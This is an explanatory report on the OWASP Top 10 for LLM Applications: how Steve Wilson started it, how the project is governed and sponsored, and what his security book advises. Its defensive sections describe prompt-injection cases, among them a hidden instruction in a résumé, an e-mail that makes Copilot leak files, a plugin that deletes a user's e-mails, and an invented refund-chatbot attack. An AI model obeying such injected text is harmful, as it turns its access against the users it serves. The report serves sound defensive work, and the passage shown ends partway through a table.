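# Steve Wilson's work on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and his writing on AI security

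## How Wilson started the list in 2023

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM Top 10) ranks the main security risks in software that connects a large language model (LLM) to users, data or other programs. An LLM is a neural network, trained on text, that produces output by predicting what comes next. Steve Wilson, a software product executive, started the list in spring 2023 and still co-leads it. His book *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, which turns the list into design advice, came out in September 2024.

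### OWASP and the web Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on secure software. Mark Curphey founded it with an e-mail in September 2001, which OWASP reproduces on its history page. Its best-known publication is a list of the ten most serious security problems in web applications. Jeff Williams announced the first edition in January 2003, in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*. Williams argued that companies were spending heavily on network security and forgetting the applications. An attack hidden inside an ordinary web request passes through a firewall, so the application's own code has to stop it.

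Most web developers of the time had never learned to write such code, and the list gave them ten things to look for. According to SecurityWeek, the payment-card industry's standards council also cites the list in its guidance on penetration testing. Public bodies have used it as an acceptance test in procurement contracts.

Nothing comparable existed for LLMs when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and companies began to build language models into their products. In the launch post, which OWASP (2023) published on 23 May, Wilson argued that people had written a lot about threats to LLMs but developers had no "single, well-organized and vetted resource". The web Top 10 still applied, since most people reach an LLM through a web application, but it did not cover what happens when a program is given instructions in English.

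### The first draft

Wilson came from product development. He told the podcast Curiouser & Curiouser that he founded an AI company when he left college in 1992. He was also an early member of the Java team at Sun Microsystems. AIMed's speaker page, *Steve Wilson*, also lists leadership posts at Oracle and Citrix, and his current job as chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In 2023 he was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications.

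Contrast was Wilson's first job in security. He explained how he got there in an early June 2023 interview on The Application Security Podcast, *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*. At a previous employer, the security team had run newly bought scanners over a cloud service's code and filed a thousand tickets in a day. The engineers spent about three months on them, and almost none of the reported problems were real.

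The fullest account of the list's origin is in the second chapter of Wilson's book, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In the spring of 2023 Wilson looked for research on LLM security and found plenty on AI in general but little organised work on LLMs. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and had ChatGPT summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from the current web Top 10 and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in a similar format. He thought the result looked interesting and sent it to Jeff Williams, the author of the original Top 10, who was by then Contrast's chief technology officer. (The chapter dates Williams's list to 2001, but that is the year OWASP began; the list followed in 2003.) Wilson did not tell Williams that the draft was "primarily machine generated". He wanted to know whether Williams would find it new and worth pursuing, and Williams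 encouraged him. OWASP's board approved the project in May.

Wilson told the same story on the podcast in June but didn't mention ChatGPT. He said he had done some research and written a top 10 "just for fun". He sent it to Williams, a little embarrassed, and Williams replied that it was better than most first attempts and that he should submit it to OWASP. Other early accounts don't mention ChatGPT either. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* describes Wilson working alone on the draft over one weekend, and OWASP credits the first version to "Steve Wilson of Contrast Security" in the project's code repository. A later official history by OWASP instead starts with "a small group of security professionals and AI researchers".

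The book's version is the most credible of these, because Wilson had little reason to invent a detail that makes his own role smaller. It does not flatly contradict the podcast, because someone who gathers the sources, sets the format and judges the result might loosely say that he wrote it. Still, Wilson was using that interview to recruit contributors, and listeners could not have known that a model had produced most of the draft they would be working on.

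The draft itself fits the book's account. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* printed its ten entries:

- prompt injection
- data leakage
- inadequate sandboxing
- unauthorised code execution
- server-side request forgery (getting a server to send requests on an attacker's behalf)
- overreliance on LLM-generated content
- inadequate AI alignment
- insufficient access controls
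- improper error handling
- training data poisoning

About half of these could appear unchanged in a list for web applications, which is not surprising given that the model followed the web Top 10.

### Nine weeks to version 1.0

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people in the world to care. Within about two weeks of the launch post, 260 people had joined the working group, and 170 of them had attended the kick-off call on 31 May. The group set itself an eight-week roadmap, which was very short for an OWASP project. Wilson explained that companies were already rushing LLM features to market, and a list that took a year to write would be out of date when it appeared. He told ReversingLabs that the hard part would be getting more than 200 experts from different disciplines to agree on ten items.

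Members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, according to the official document (OWASP, 2023), though Infosecurity Magazine put the number at over 45. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Version 0.5 appeared on 1 July, five weeks after Wilson's draft. By then the group had more than 370 members, about 100 of them active. In the announcement (OWASP, 2023), Wilson called his draft a "straw man" and said that the group had kept half of its entries and replaced the rest. The version 0.5 list (OWASP, 2023) clearly retains prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The fifth entry kept is probably insufficient access controls, renamed "permission issues". The group dropped sandboxing, request forgery and error handling as separate entries and added supply chain, denial of service and insecure output handling.

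For version 0.9, the release candidate, sub-teams of at least 12 experts each reviewed every entry. OWASP merged two vulnerabilities into one and added another that had just missed the earlier cut (OWASP, 2023). Comparing the two lists shows that "permission issues" and "insecure plugins" became "insecure plugin design", and that "model theft" was added. Version 1.0 followed on 1 August, according to OWASP's slides (OWASP, 2023), nine weeks after the kick-off call. Version 1.1, a light revision, came out in October with Ads Dawson as release lead.

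The team ranked the vulnerabilities by expert judgement. In a second interview that August, The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, Wilson described "a lot of spreadsheets and a lot of votings" and said that prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable weakness at the time. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team had weighed how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLMs. Insecure plugin design ranks lower than prompt injection because it matters only to those who add plugins, while prompt injection threatens anyone who uses any model.

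None of this involved counting incidents, and Wilson said at the start that he expected later editions to draw more on real breaches. The order also settled early, with seven of the ten entries, including the top five, holding the same places in version 1.0 as in version 0.5.

### The ten entries

The 2023 list contains the following risks. The résumé example comes from OWASP, and the other examples come from the August interview with Wilson and Gavin Klondike, a security consultant who co-wrote the first two entries.

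| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Text from a user or a document makes the model act against the developer's intent | A job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé |
| 2. Insecure output handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it | LangChain, a programming library, fed output straight into a Python interpreter, so attackers could run commands |
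| 3. Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with the text from which the model learns | Users turned Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot, toxic by talking to it |
| 4. Model denial of service | An attacker uses up the model's computing capacity | One-sentence requests for five-paragraph essays, in quick succession |
| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model, dataset or plugin from outside brings a flaw with it | Intruders with stolen keys uploaded tainted models to the sharing site Hugging Face |
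| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data | One customer obtains another's records from a model trained on both |
| 7. Insecure plugin design | A plugin accepts the model's requests with too few checks | A web page got ChatGPT to delete a reader's e-mails through the Zapier plugin, until Zapier added a confirmation step |
| 8. Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | A user without the right to perform an action has the model perform it |
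| 9. Overreliance | People or systems trust the output without oversight | Lawyers filed a brief with case law that GPT-4 had invented |
| 10. Model theft | An outsider copies the model | A rival trains a cheap imitation on the model's answers |

Attackers tend to combine these weaknesses. Wilson said an attack might begin with prompt injection and then exploit two or three others before it does any harm.

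### Why a hidden line in a résumé works

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the user types the injected text. In Wilson's example, a friend asked ChatGPT for ten websites with pirated software, and it refused. The friend then agreed that such sites sounded dangerous and asked for a list of the ten to avoid. In the indirect form, an attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, and the person using the model may be the victim.

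In version 0.9, OWASP gave an example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiting firm uses an LLM to review résumés, and an applicant uploads a PDF containing an instruction to praise the applicant, written in size-one type that matches the background. A recruiter who opens the file doesn't see the instruction, but the software extracts the text regardless of its size or colour and places it in the model's input next to the developer's request for an assessment. Nothing in that input reliably marks the developer's text as an instruction and the applicant's as material to be assessed. If the model follows the applicant's instruction, the recruiter reads that this candidate would be a perfect fit for any job.

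In SQL injection, a related problem, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can defend against it because SQL looks different from ordinary text. Wilson pointed out that a program can search the input for SQL or strip out the characters that would let it run. An English instruction inside an English document doesn't look different from the text around it. OWASP advised developers to label outside content as untrusted, but the label is only more text for the model to process. For this reason OWASP wrote that "there is no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". Wilson thought that prompt injection had as much in common with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, as with SQL injection. He already doubted that training alone would cure prompt injection.

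OWASP's remaining advice was therefore about the system around the model. It told developers to give the LLM only the access it needs, require the user's approval for actions such as deleting e-mail, and treat the LLM as an untrusted user. These measures work well when the danger is an action the model might take. They help less with the résumé, because there the model only returns a false assessment, and the harm comes when a recruiter believes it.

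### What counts as a vulnerability

The group disagreed on several questions, including whether a recruiter's misplaced trust belongs on a security list. Wilson had not expected such heated debate over what counts as a vulnerability. In June he said that the first draft read like any other OWASP list until you noticed how many entries depended on human factors, and that he found himself using the term "AI safety" more than "AI security". He gave privacy law as an example. A company knows how to delete a customer's record from a database, but nobody knew how to remove it from a trained model. Another example was bias, which exposes a company to risk even when there is no intruder. Wilson expected the line between safety and security to become very blurred.

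Members disagreed most sharply about excessive agency. Wilson recalled in August that some said it was not a security problem, while others said it was the biggest one on the list. He conceded that it was not a traditional vulnerability by itself, but argued that developers were connecting databases and plugins to something very fast and knowledgeable that had "less common sense than a two year old". He compared the result to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that locks an astronaut out of the ship. Klondike argued more tightly that if the model is allowed to perform a function and the user is not, the user can ask the model to do it. Security people have long called this privilege escalation, so at least this part of the entry is a security problem.

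By version 0.5, the list had dropped the first draft's entry on "Inadequate AI alignment", meaning that a model's objectives do not match its intended use. It had added excessive agency, with the advice that LLMs "should not self-police" and that controls belong in the interfaces to other systems. A developer who uses a model from OpenAI has little control over its objectives but can decide what to connect it to.

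Overreliance is harder to defend as a vulnerability because it can cause harm without an attacker, as it did for the lawyers with the invented case law. Chris Hughes, a security executive, told ReversingLabs that it was one of the most pertinent risks on the draft but not necessarily "a direct technical vulnerability". Wilson argued in Infosecurity Magazine that such risks become relevant because LLMs are built from human language. He gave a better answer in the August interview. Models that write code sometimes produce names of software packages that don't exist, and they tend to repeat the same names. Attackers had begun to publish malicious packages under those names and wait for a developer's coding assistant to add them to the developer's project. In the 2026 list, as given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, excessive agency has risen from eighth place to third, and no entry is called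 overreliance, though "misinformation" covers some of the same risks.

### Early uptake

The US Department of Health and Human Services referred to version 0.5 in a July 2023 advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector, before the final version was published, Infosecurity Magazine reported. OWASP had described version 0.5 as a preview. The department probably used a draft only weeks old more because it lacked alternatives than because it had a settled view of the draft's quality. Still, Wilson had hoped for this kind of use, since he wanted the list to become a foundation for regulators and standards bodies. Among vendors, Contrast Security soon released a check for prompt injection in software that uses OpenAI's models. Its announcement cited the new list's top entry and Wilson's part in leading the project.

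## Who runs the project and for whom they work

### From one list to a project

In 2024 the working group began to write for people other than developers. In April it released a checklist for chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who answer for a company's security, and in September it released a guide to deepfakes. According to OWASP, the group released a guide in October to the security products on the market, matched to the Top 10 risks they address. In December the group started work on agents, which are LLM applications that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools and other software. Wilson later explained why the project had to expand beyond a list for developers. He did so in SC Media's *Inside the OWASP GenAI Security Project*, a podcast segment that the project sponsored.

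OWASP gives flagship status to a few projects that it considers mature, active and strategically important. In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, Springett (2025), the vice-chair of OWASP's global board, asked its project committee in February 2025 to review the LLM Top 10 and another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, for that status. Scott Clinton, who leads the LLM project with Wilson, replied that it had gained five sponsors in a month and was about to change its name, as the committee had suggested, so that the list would be one initiative among several. Björn Kimminich then reported from the committee's meeting that its endorsement was not needed and that the decision belonged to the board alone, because the committee could not see the "strategic or political factors" involved. Springett objected that the committee's charter promised a recommendation, but said he would put a motion to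 the board anyway.

The motion evidently passed. On 27 March OWASP (2025) announced that the LLM Top 10 had become the GenAI Security Project and gained flagship status. According to OWASP, the AI Exchange also became a flagship that month. Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said that promotion requires a board vote "after a thorough evaluation". Since the project committee had left the decision to the board, flagship status is better evidence of the project's importance to OWASP than of the list's technical quality.

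The community has grown quickly, but it is hard to say by how much. OWASP reported more than 5,500 members in November 2024 and nearly 8,000 in March 2025. Clinton counted over 10,000 in February 2025 by adding up Slack, LinkedIn and the newsletter. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced more than 30,000 members, all on LinkedIn, where people can join with one click. Far fewer people do the work. OWASP counted about 600 contributing experts in March 2025 and credits "hundreds" with the 2026 list.

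### How the project makes decisions

Under the rules in OWASP's *Project Governance*, people gain authority by contributing over time. Most decisions are made by "lazy consensus", in which a member posts a proposal and it passes if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. Disputes go to the leader of the initiative concerned, then to a core team and finally to the project's own board. Questions of strategy or legal standing need a formal vote. Anyone may give an opinion on these, but only initiative leaders, core team members and board members have binding votes.

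A newcomer who wants one of those votes can propose an initiative. The one- to two-page proposal sets out goals, deliverables and contributors, and includes a version of the initiative that costs nothing. The core team reviews it, normally within four weeks, and then votes on it with the board. If a simple majority approves, the proposer leads the initiative and joins the core team. The board appoints the other core members to specific jobs, such as technical lead.

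The sitting board and the core team elect board members to staggered two-year terms. Two-thirds of the board can remove a member, and the board can rewrite the rules without asking anyone else. Ordinary contributors do not elect anyone. This makes it hard for a company to take over the project by signing up its staff as contributors, but it also means the leaders largely choose their own successors.

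### The leaders

The table covers the five board members and Rock Lambros, who co-leads the list with Wilson but is not on the board. Most of the details come from OWASP's *Leadership & Contributors*. Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks' *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era* is the source for Dawson's employer.

| Name | Role in the project | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Wilson | Founder of the list and its co-lead, co-chair | Exabeam |
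| Scott Clinton | Co-founder of the project, co-chair | None named; board and advisory posts at technology companies |
| Ads Dawson | Technical lead | Dreadnode |
| Sandy Dunn | Co-lead for AI governance | Knowtion Health |
| John Sotiropoulos | Co-lead for agent security | Deep Cyber, his own company |
| Rock Lambros | Co-lead of the list | Zenity, and his own consultancy, RockCyber |

Wilson is the public face of the list. Clinton runs strategy, operations and growth, and speaks for the sponsorship programme. He has spent about 20 years building businesses and industry consortia around open-source software. The leadership page lists both men as co-chairs, but the September 2026 announcement calls Clinton "chair" and Wilson a founder and board member. That may be loose wording, or Wilson may have stepped back from running the wider project. Lambros, a former CISO with 30 years' experience,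 also works on the agent security initiative and the AI Exchange.

Several of the other initiative leaders work for large companies that have to secure their own AI systems, including SAP, Salesforce, the drug maker AbbVie and UnitedHealth Group.

### Ads Dawson's work on the list

Dawson is a founding member. In a June 2024 interview, WE'RE IN!'s *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, he recalled that he had just started a job in AI when he saw what he thinks was a LinkedIn post about the project, and that he joined to improve his skills. The job was at Cohere, which builds language models. He became a "vulnerability expert" in the project, someone who proposes and maintains entries. According to MLOps Community's *Guarding LLM and NLP APIs* (2023), three of the ten entries in the 2023 list were his: training data poisoning, sensitive information disclosure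 and model theft.

He also led the release of version 1.1 in October 2023. The team dealt with 35 suggestions from the community and clarified the differences between related risks, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023). The team also added the list's first diagram of where the risks arise in a typical LLM application.

Much of the technical lead's work is less visible. The project keeps its text on GitHub, where contributors submit changes and a maintainer accepts, or merges, them. The activity log that OWASP publishes there records 18 merges between 20 and 25 May 2024, all by Dawson, when the group was collecting candidates for its next edition. Ten brought in other people's submissions, six added candidates of his own, and two moved the group's data-gathering work into the main repository and put a colleague in charge of it.

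One of his candidates, improper error handling, had been in Wilson's first draft, but the group had dropped it and did not restore it. Another, unrestricted resource consumption, was similar to an entry Wilson had submitted on 19 May. The 2025 list included this idea as "unbounded consumption", which replaced denial of service and covers runaway costs as well as outages (OWASP, 2024).

Dawson also opened many of the requests for improvement that OWASP tracks on the site. In October 2023 he asked for each entry to be matched to CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the 2026 list includes this mapping.

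By the time of the interview, the working group had over a thousand members. Dawson said it had a Slack channel for each vulnerability, where anyone could question the text and people who knew the subject would answer. The debates about prompt injection ran so long that he had to mute that channel to get his own work done.

### LLM security as API security

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A company that adds a chatbot to its website often sends each question to a model through an API. Dawson has argued since the project's first weeks that security teams already know much of what they need to protect such a system. He and a colleague from Cohere gave a talk on the subject, *Securing LLM and NLP APIs* (Dawson and Krause, 2023), at an API conference in June 2023.

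Wilson's argument in the 2024 interview starts with what the model adds to an application. Most of a chatbot application is ordinary software on an ordinary network, and the usual controls still apply to it. Some attacks on the model are also familiar. Running up a company's computing bill, or copying a model by collecting its answers, takes a great many requests. Rate limiting, which caps the number of requests a user may make, hampers both attacks, and OWASP's separate list of API risks already included unrestricted resource consumption.

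To find out what else is needed, Dawson recommends threat modelling. A team maps the system, works out what an attacker could do at each point and decides which of those threats matter most. He wants teams to start at the design stage, involve the developers, and cover the model's training as well as the surrounding software. A team should consider threats beyond those in the Top 10, and some entries will not apply. A company that plugs in a freely available model has little reason to fear model theft, but it has more to worry about if it connects that model to an internal database. Dawson admitted that the entries "aren't as contextual as I would like".

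The comparison with APIs works less well for prompt injection, the top entry. Dawson said that an attacker can rephrase a prompt in countless ways. A rate limit slows down someone trying thousands of phrasings, but the applicant with a hidden line in a résumé needs only one request. Data poisoning is another exception, because the damage happens before anyone sends the model a request. Dawson said developers who train on text from across the internet do not own that text and cannot verify it. His case for threat modelling still holds, since a team that maps its system should notice that it is feeding strangers' documents to a model.

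Dawson developed the approach at greater length in *AI-Native LLM Security* (Malik, Huang and Dawson, 2025), a 416-page book that Packt published in December 2025. He wrote it with Vaibhav Malik and Ken Huang, two other contributors to the list, who had written nine of the ten outside submissions he merged in that week of May 2024. An early chapter covers trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees and must be checked. Four chapters cover the OWASP list, and one of these adapts it to different kinds of deployment, addressing the weakness Dawson had complained about.

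Malik and colleagues had trouble keeping their book up to date with their own project. They explain in the preface that they began writing almost two years earlier. OWASP had since replaced the 2023 list, so they added an appendix that maps the old entries to the 2025 ones. The 2026 list came out nine months after the book's publication.

### Sponsors and employers

Wilson has worked for security vendors throughout his time on the list. In June 2023 he told The Application Security Podcast that vendors could not easily write tools for LLM security until someone had listed the vulnerabilities and how to mitigate them. Asked about such tools, he said his employer, Contrast, was "absolutely" looking at the area and that others surely were too. Contrast released its check for prompt injection soon after the list came out.

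His current employer, Exabeam, also sells products in this field. In June 2026 it launched Agent Behavior Verification and released Praxen, an open-source framework, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026). Both are meant to help companies check an agent's security and governance before deploying it. Ten weeks later, in the announcement of the 2026 list, Wilson called for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

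Wilson was already defending the view that excessive agency is a security risk in August 2023, almost three years before Exabeam's product. His opinion probably came first, so it would be wrong to conclude that he shaped the list to suit the product.

Lambros's position is similar. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and in the same announcement its co-founder Michael Bargury welcomed the rise of excessive agency to third place because it "tells enterprises where to start". He also said that the experts' ranking and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on this risk and, if he is right, the entry could have risen without a vendor's influence.

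Vendors also pay for some of the work. OWASP began to take sponsors for the project in November 2024, saying that the foundation's own resources were limited. The first eleven included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer, Lakera and Synack, which had interviewed Dawson on its podcast that June. OWASP announced nine more in April 2025, including Trend Micro, ByteDance and SplxAI, and another four in September 2026. None of the three announcements lists Exabeam as a sponsor. OWASP tells sponsors that they will gain insight into the industry and a better reputation as "a thought leader". Some sponsors also contribute material; PromptArmor, for example, said in 2024 that it was supplying its research on AI threats. Clinton says sponsorship helps the project keep its guidance "open and neutral".

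The guide to security products links the list to the market more directly. It matches products to the Top 10 risks, so a company that sells a defence against one of them has a reason to want that risk on the list. OWASP has since expanded the guide into an interactive directory.

None of this is evidence that a sponsor or employer has changed an entry, and the project has some protection against it. The list's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Exabeam's competitors can therefore build on it as freely as Exabeam can. But the licence only covers use of the text after publication, not how the entries are written.

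With hundreds of contributors and a broad vote on the entries, one company would struggle to push an entry through. The vote offers less protection against an interest that many voters share, and anyone who sells AI security benefits when customers take the risks seriously. The incident data behind the 2026 list should help with this, because outsiders can compare it with the experts' judgement.

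The governance rules require the project to document and publish major decisions, which makes quiet interference harder. They do not require leaders to declare a financial interest or to abstain when a decision affects their employer. The leadership page discloses some of these interests informally by naming Wilson's and Lambros's employers, but it does not name Dawson's employer or the technology companies that Clinton advises. Dunn's entry describes her as CISO of Knowtion Health and does not mention SPLX, which joined the sponsors as SplxAI. SC Media's *Sandy Dunn* lists her as CISO of SPLX. A short public register of such posts, with dates, would let readers judge these connections.

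## What "The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security" teaches

### From a list of problems to a design

O'Reilly, the technology publisher, e-mailed Wilson a couple of months after he started the list and asked if he wanted to write a book on the subject. He spent about a year working on *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, a 200-page book that came out in September 2024.

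By then, companies were keeping LLMs out of their products because the list had shown them what could go wrong and they had no answers, Wilson told ITSPmagazine in an episode also called *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*. He had not wanted the list to have this effect. Top 10 lists are "fundamentally mostly lists of problems", he said a month after the book's publication on another podcast, AI or Not, in the episode *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*. He wrote the book to show how to design an application around those problems. In its last pages, he tells companies that the biggest risk is to do nothing.

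Although its title addresses developers, the book contains almost no code, because its readers work in too many languages and frameworks. Wilson wrote it for security specialists who are new to AI and for AI specialists whose earlier systems were never exposed to the public. Help Net Security's review, *The Developer’s Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, notes that the book is not an official OWASP product, so the advice is Wilson's own and did not go through the votes that shaped the list.

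The first three chapters cover the technology and the list's history. Chapters 4 to 9 expand on all ten entries of the 2023 list, in a different order. The chapter titles below come from Ali Sol's *Book Summary*, a developer's notes on the book.

| Chapter | 2023 entries | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Prompt Injection | Prompt injection | Types of attack, and the limits of each defence |
| 5. Can Your LLM Know Too Much? | Sensitive information disclosure | The routes by which a model acquires data |
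| 6. Do Language Models Dream of Electric Sheep? | Overreliance | Why models invent facts, and how to make it rarer |
| 7. Trust No One | Insecure output handling, excessive agency | Filters on what the model writes and limits on what it can do |
| 8. Don't Lose Your Wallet | Model denial of service, model theft | Attacks that run up the owner's bill |
| 9. Find the Weakest Link | Supply chain, training data poisoning, insecure plugin design | Inventories of models and datasets |

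The last three chapters cover science fiction, the development process and a closing checklist. The most detailed public account of all twelve chapters is Metacast's podcast episode *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (2025), whose hosts are probably AI-generated. It agrees with Wilson's own talks and slides on the main methods, but it is the only source for some of the smaller details below.

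### Why Wilson starts with Tay

Wilson's first chapter, "Chatbots Breaking Bad," describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned toxic in 2016. Someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to Tay's Twitter account and urged others to flood it with racist messages. Users made Tay echo them with a "repeat after me" feature. Tay also learned from its conversations, so it began to produce similar language without being asked. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours.

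Wilson classifies the attack on Tay as prompt injection combined with data poisoning. The design was at fault because it let strangers' messages become training material without an effective check. Wilson emphasizes that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the failure.

The later cases concern who is liable for a chatbot's errors. Air Canada's bot gave a customer wrong information about fares, and the airline argued unsuccessfully that the bot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. When lawyers filed case law that a chatbot had invented, the court fined them and their firm. A company that puts a bot in front of customers should therefore expect to be held responsible for what the bot tells them.

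Wilson writes of "an exponential increase in significant incidents", but his evidence is a list of seven cases from 2023 and 2024. The chapter gives no yearly counts, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

### Drawing the trust boundaries

Chapter 3 teaches developers to draw a diagram with the model in the middle, surrounded by everything that sends it data or receives data from it: users, training data, web pages, company databases and other software. Each line between the model and one of these is a trust boundary. At each boundary, developers ask who could have written the data that crosses it and what the application should check before letting it through.

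Where the model runs also matters. Using a supplier's model over the internet sends a company's data outside the company. If the company hosts an open model itself, its data stays in-house, but the company also takes on any flaws that came with the model.

Wilson divides LLM applications into chatbots, which answer open-ended questions, copilots, which work with a user's own data, and agents, which pursue a goal with little human help. The diagram gets more crowded from chatbots to agents. His example on AI or Not was Microsoft's Copilot, which can read a user's e-mail. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and Copilot uses its legitimate access to the user's files to send some of them to the attacker. Security people call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its authority like this. On the diagram, the attack crosses one line on the way in and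 another on the way out, so the developer has two chances to stop it.

### Limiting what the model knows

A model can get data from its training, from documents it looks up, or from its users. Wilson uses Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on billions of real chat messages, as a warning about all three. According to Metacast, the chatbot began to reveal people's names and home addresses. In slides from May 2024 that OWASP published, Wilson wrote that generative AI "cannot keep secrets". He advised assuming that users can reach any company data the model can reach.

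This is a reason to give the model as little as possible, but a model with too little information makes things up. Wilson compares an LLM answering from memory to a student taking a closed-book test after reading the whole internet. Both will often guess. The remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which makes the test open-book. The application first fetches the relevant documents and places them in the model's input along with the question. Exabeam's copilot gets a few kilobytes of facts about a suspicious login and only has to put them into plain English. Wilson says it rarely invents anything.

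Wilson advises developers to choose those documents carefully, supplying what the task needs and leaving out personal or confidential data that it doesn't. With a database, that can mean giving the model a view of only certain columns instead of the tables themselves.

### Zero trust

In 2009, the analyst John Kindervag set out zero trust, the network security principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside the company's own network. Wilson applies this principle to the model itself, which he tells developers to treat as something "between a confused deputy and an enemy sleeper agent".

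Wilson starts with the weakness of input filters. A filter that blocks the word "napalm" also blocks questions about its use in the Vietnam War, and it misses requests about napalm written in another language or character encoding. Developers can train a second model to spot attacks, but attackers adapt to that too. Some hostile text will therefore reach the model, and whoever wrote it may control the output, so the application has to check output as strictly as input.

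Chapter 7 describes filters for toxic language, for personal data such as card numbers, and for anything that another program might run as code. The last kind is the easiest, because web developers have for years encoded text before a browser displays it and passed values to a database separately from the commands.

The other half of zero trust is limiting what the model can do. Wilson told ITSPmagazine about a copilot that suggests stock trades. Users like it and ask why it can't make the trades itself. If the product manager agrees, bad advice that a user could have ignored becomes a loss. Wilson would limit such a system's features and permissions, and require a person's approval wherever health, safety or money is at stake or the action can't be undone.

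Security teams already have a rule, least privilege, that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. Wilson thinks this doesn't go far enough. In his talk *Building Secure AI Agents* (Wilson, 2025), he said that excessive agency is more about not giving the bot a task you can't trust it with. In the trading example, least privilege would limit the copilot to one brokerage account, but Wilson asks whether it should trade at all.

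### Costs, suppliers and testing

Most companies pay for an LLM by the amount of text it processes, so an attacker can run up their bill with long or computationally demanding requests, without taking the service down. Wilson calls this "denial of wallet". The defences in chapter 8 are rate limits, caps on request length, and alerts when spending passes a threshold.

Wilson begins his discussion of supply chain security with ordinary software. Equifax lost the data of nearly 150 million people in 2017 because it had not patched one open-source component. An LLM application has the same kinds of components, plus a model and the data behind it. Wilson recommends a machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), an inventory of the models, datasets and software in the application. If someone finds that a dataset is poisoned, the company can check whether its application uses that dataset. But an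 inventory can't show that a model is safe. As Wilson said in 2025, a model is billions of numbers, and no scanner can search them for a vulnerability the way it searches source code.

Testing is also harder because a model may answer the same question differently each time, so a developer can't write one test with one right answer. Wilson suggests thinking of "education and evaluation" instead of development and testing. Tools such as Garak, an open-source scanner, send a model many attacks and assess the replies. Wilson also wants companies to set up a red team, a group that attacks the company's own system. Unlike a conventional penetration test, which happens at one point in time, a red team continues its attacks as the system changes.

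Once the application is running, Wilson wants the company to log every prompt and response, collect the logs in a central security system and look for unusual behaviour. This is sensible advice, and Exabeam sells products for doing it.

### HAL and the alien mothership

In chapter 10, "Learning from Future History" (2024), Wilson uses the 2023 list to analyse two films. In one, *Independence Day*, the heroes upload a virus to an alien mothership. Wilson imagines that an LLM runs the ship. It accepts a hostile message (prompt injection) and passes commands to the shields unchecked (insecure output handling), and no alien questions its orders (overreliance).

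His other case is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL kills most of the crew. Drawing on the sequel, Wilson reads this as a supply chain failure, because government agents changed HAL's programming after its makers had finished and nobody on the mission knew. HAL also had excessive agency. It could do so much harm because it controlled life support with no human check.

The films are useful because they show the whole chain of events, which companies seldom publish after a real breach, though they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. In both stories, a check at one more boundary would have prevented most of the damage.

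### The RAISE checklist

The final chapter, Wilson's *A Practical Framework for Responsible AI Security* (2024), condenses the book into a checklist called RAISE, for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Software Engineering. The published summaries and Wilson's slides from May 2024 list the same six steps. Wilson once recalled "about 10" items, and he may have been counting the extra points that the slides include under two of the steps.

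1. Limit the domain. A fashion chatbot should discuss fashion and nothing else.
2. Balance the knowledge base. Give the model enough to answer well, and nothing it doesn't need.
3. Implement zero trust. Screen what goes into the model and what comes out.
4. Manage the supply chain. Choose models and datasets with care and keep an ML-BOM.
5. Build an AI red team.
6. Monitor continuously.

The order makes sense because a narrow domain makes every later step easier. The model needs less data, and the red team has fewer functions to attack. A car dealer in Watsonville, California, didn't restrict its chatbot to a narrow domain, and a visitor got it to offer him a new Chevrolet for a dollar.

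### An illustration: the refund chatbot

This invented example shows how the steps work together. An online shop has a chatbot that reads customers' e-mails, searches the order database and issues refunds. A customer who paid £40 for a kettle e-mails to ask for a refund. The e-mail ends with instructions in white text for the chatbot to refund £400 to a different card and include the addresses of the last ten customers in its reply.

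In a careless design, the model can search the whole database and send any amount to any card. If it follows the instructions in the hidden text, the shop loses £400 and leaks ten addresses. A developer who drew the diagram would have found six boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail to model | Text that anyone could have written | Remove hidden text, scan for instructions, cap the length |
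| Model to database | A search request | Ordinary code restricts the search to the logged-in customer; read-only access |
| Database to model | Order records | No card numbers or other customers' data |
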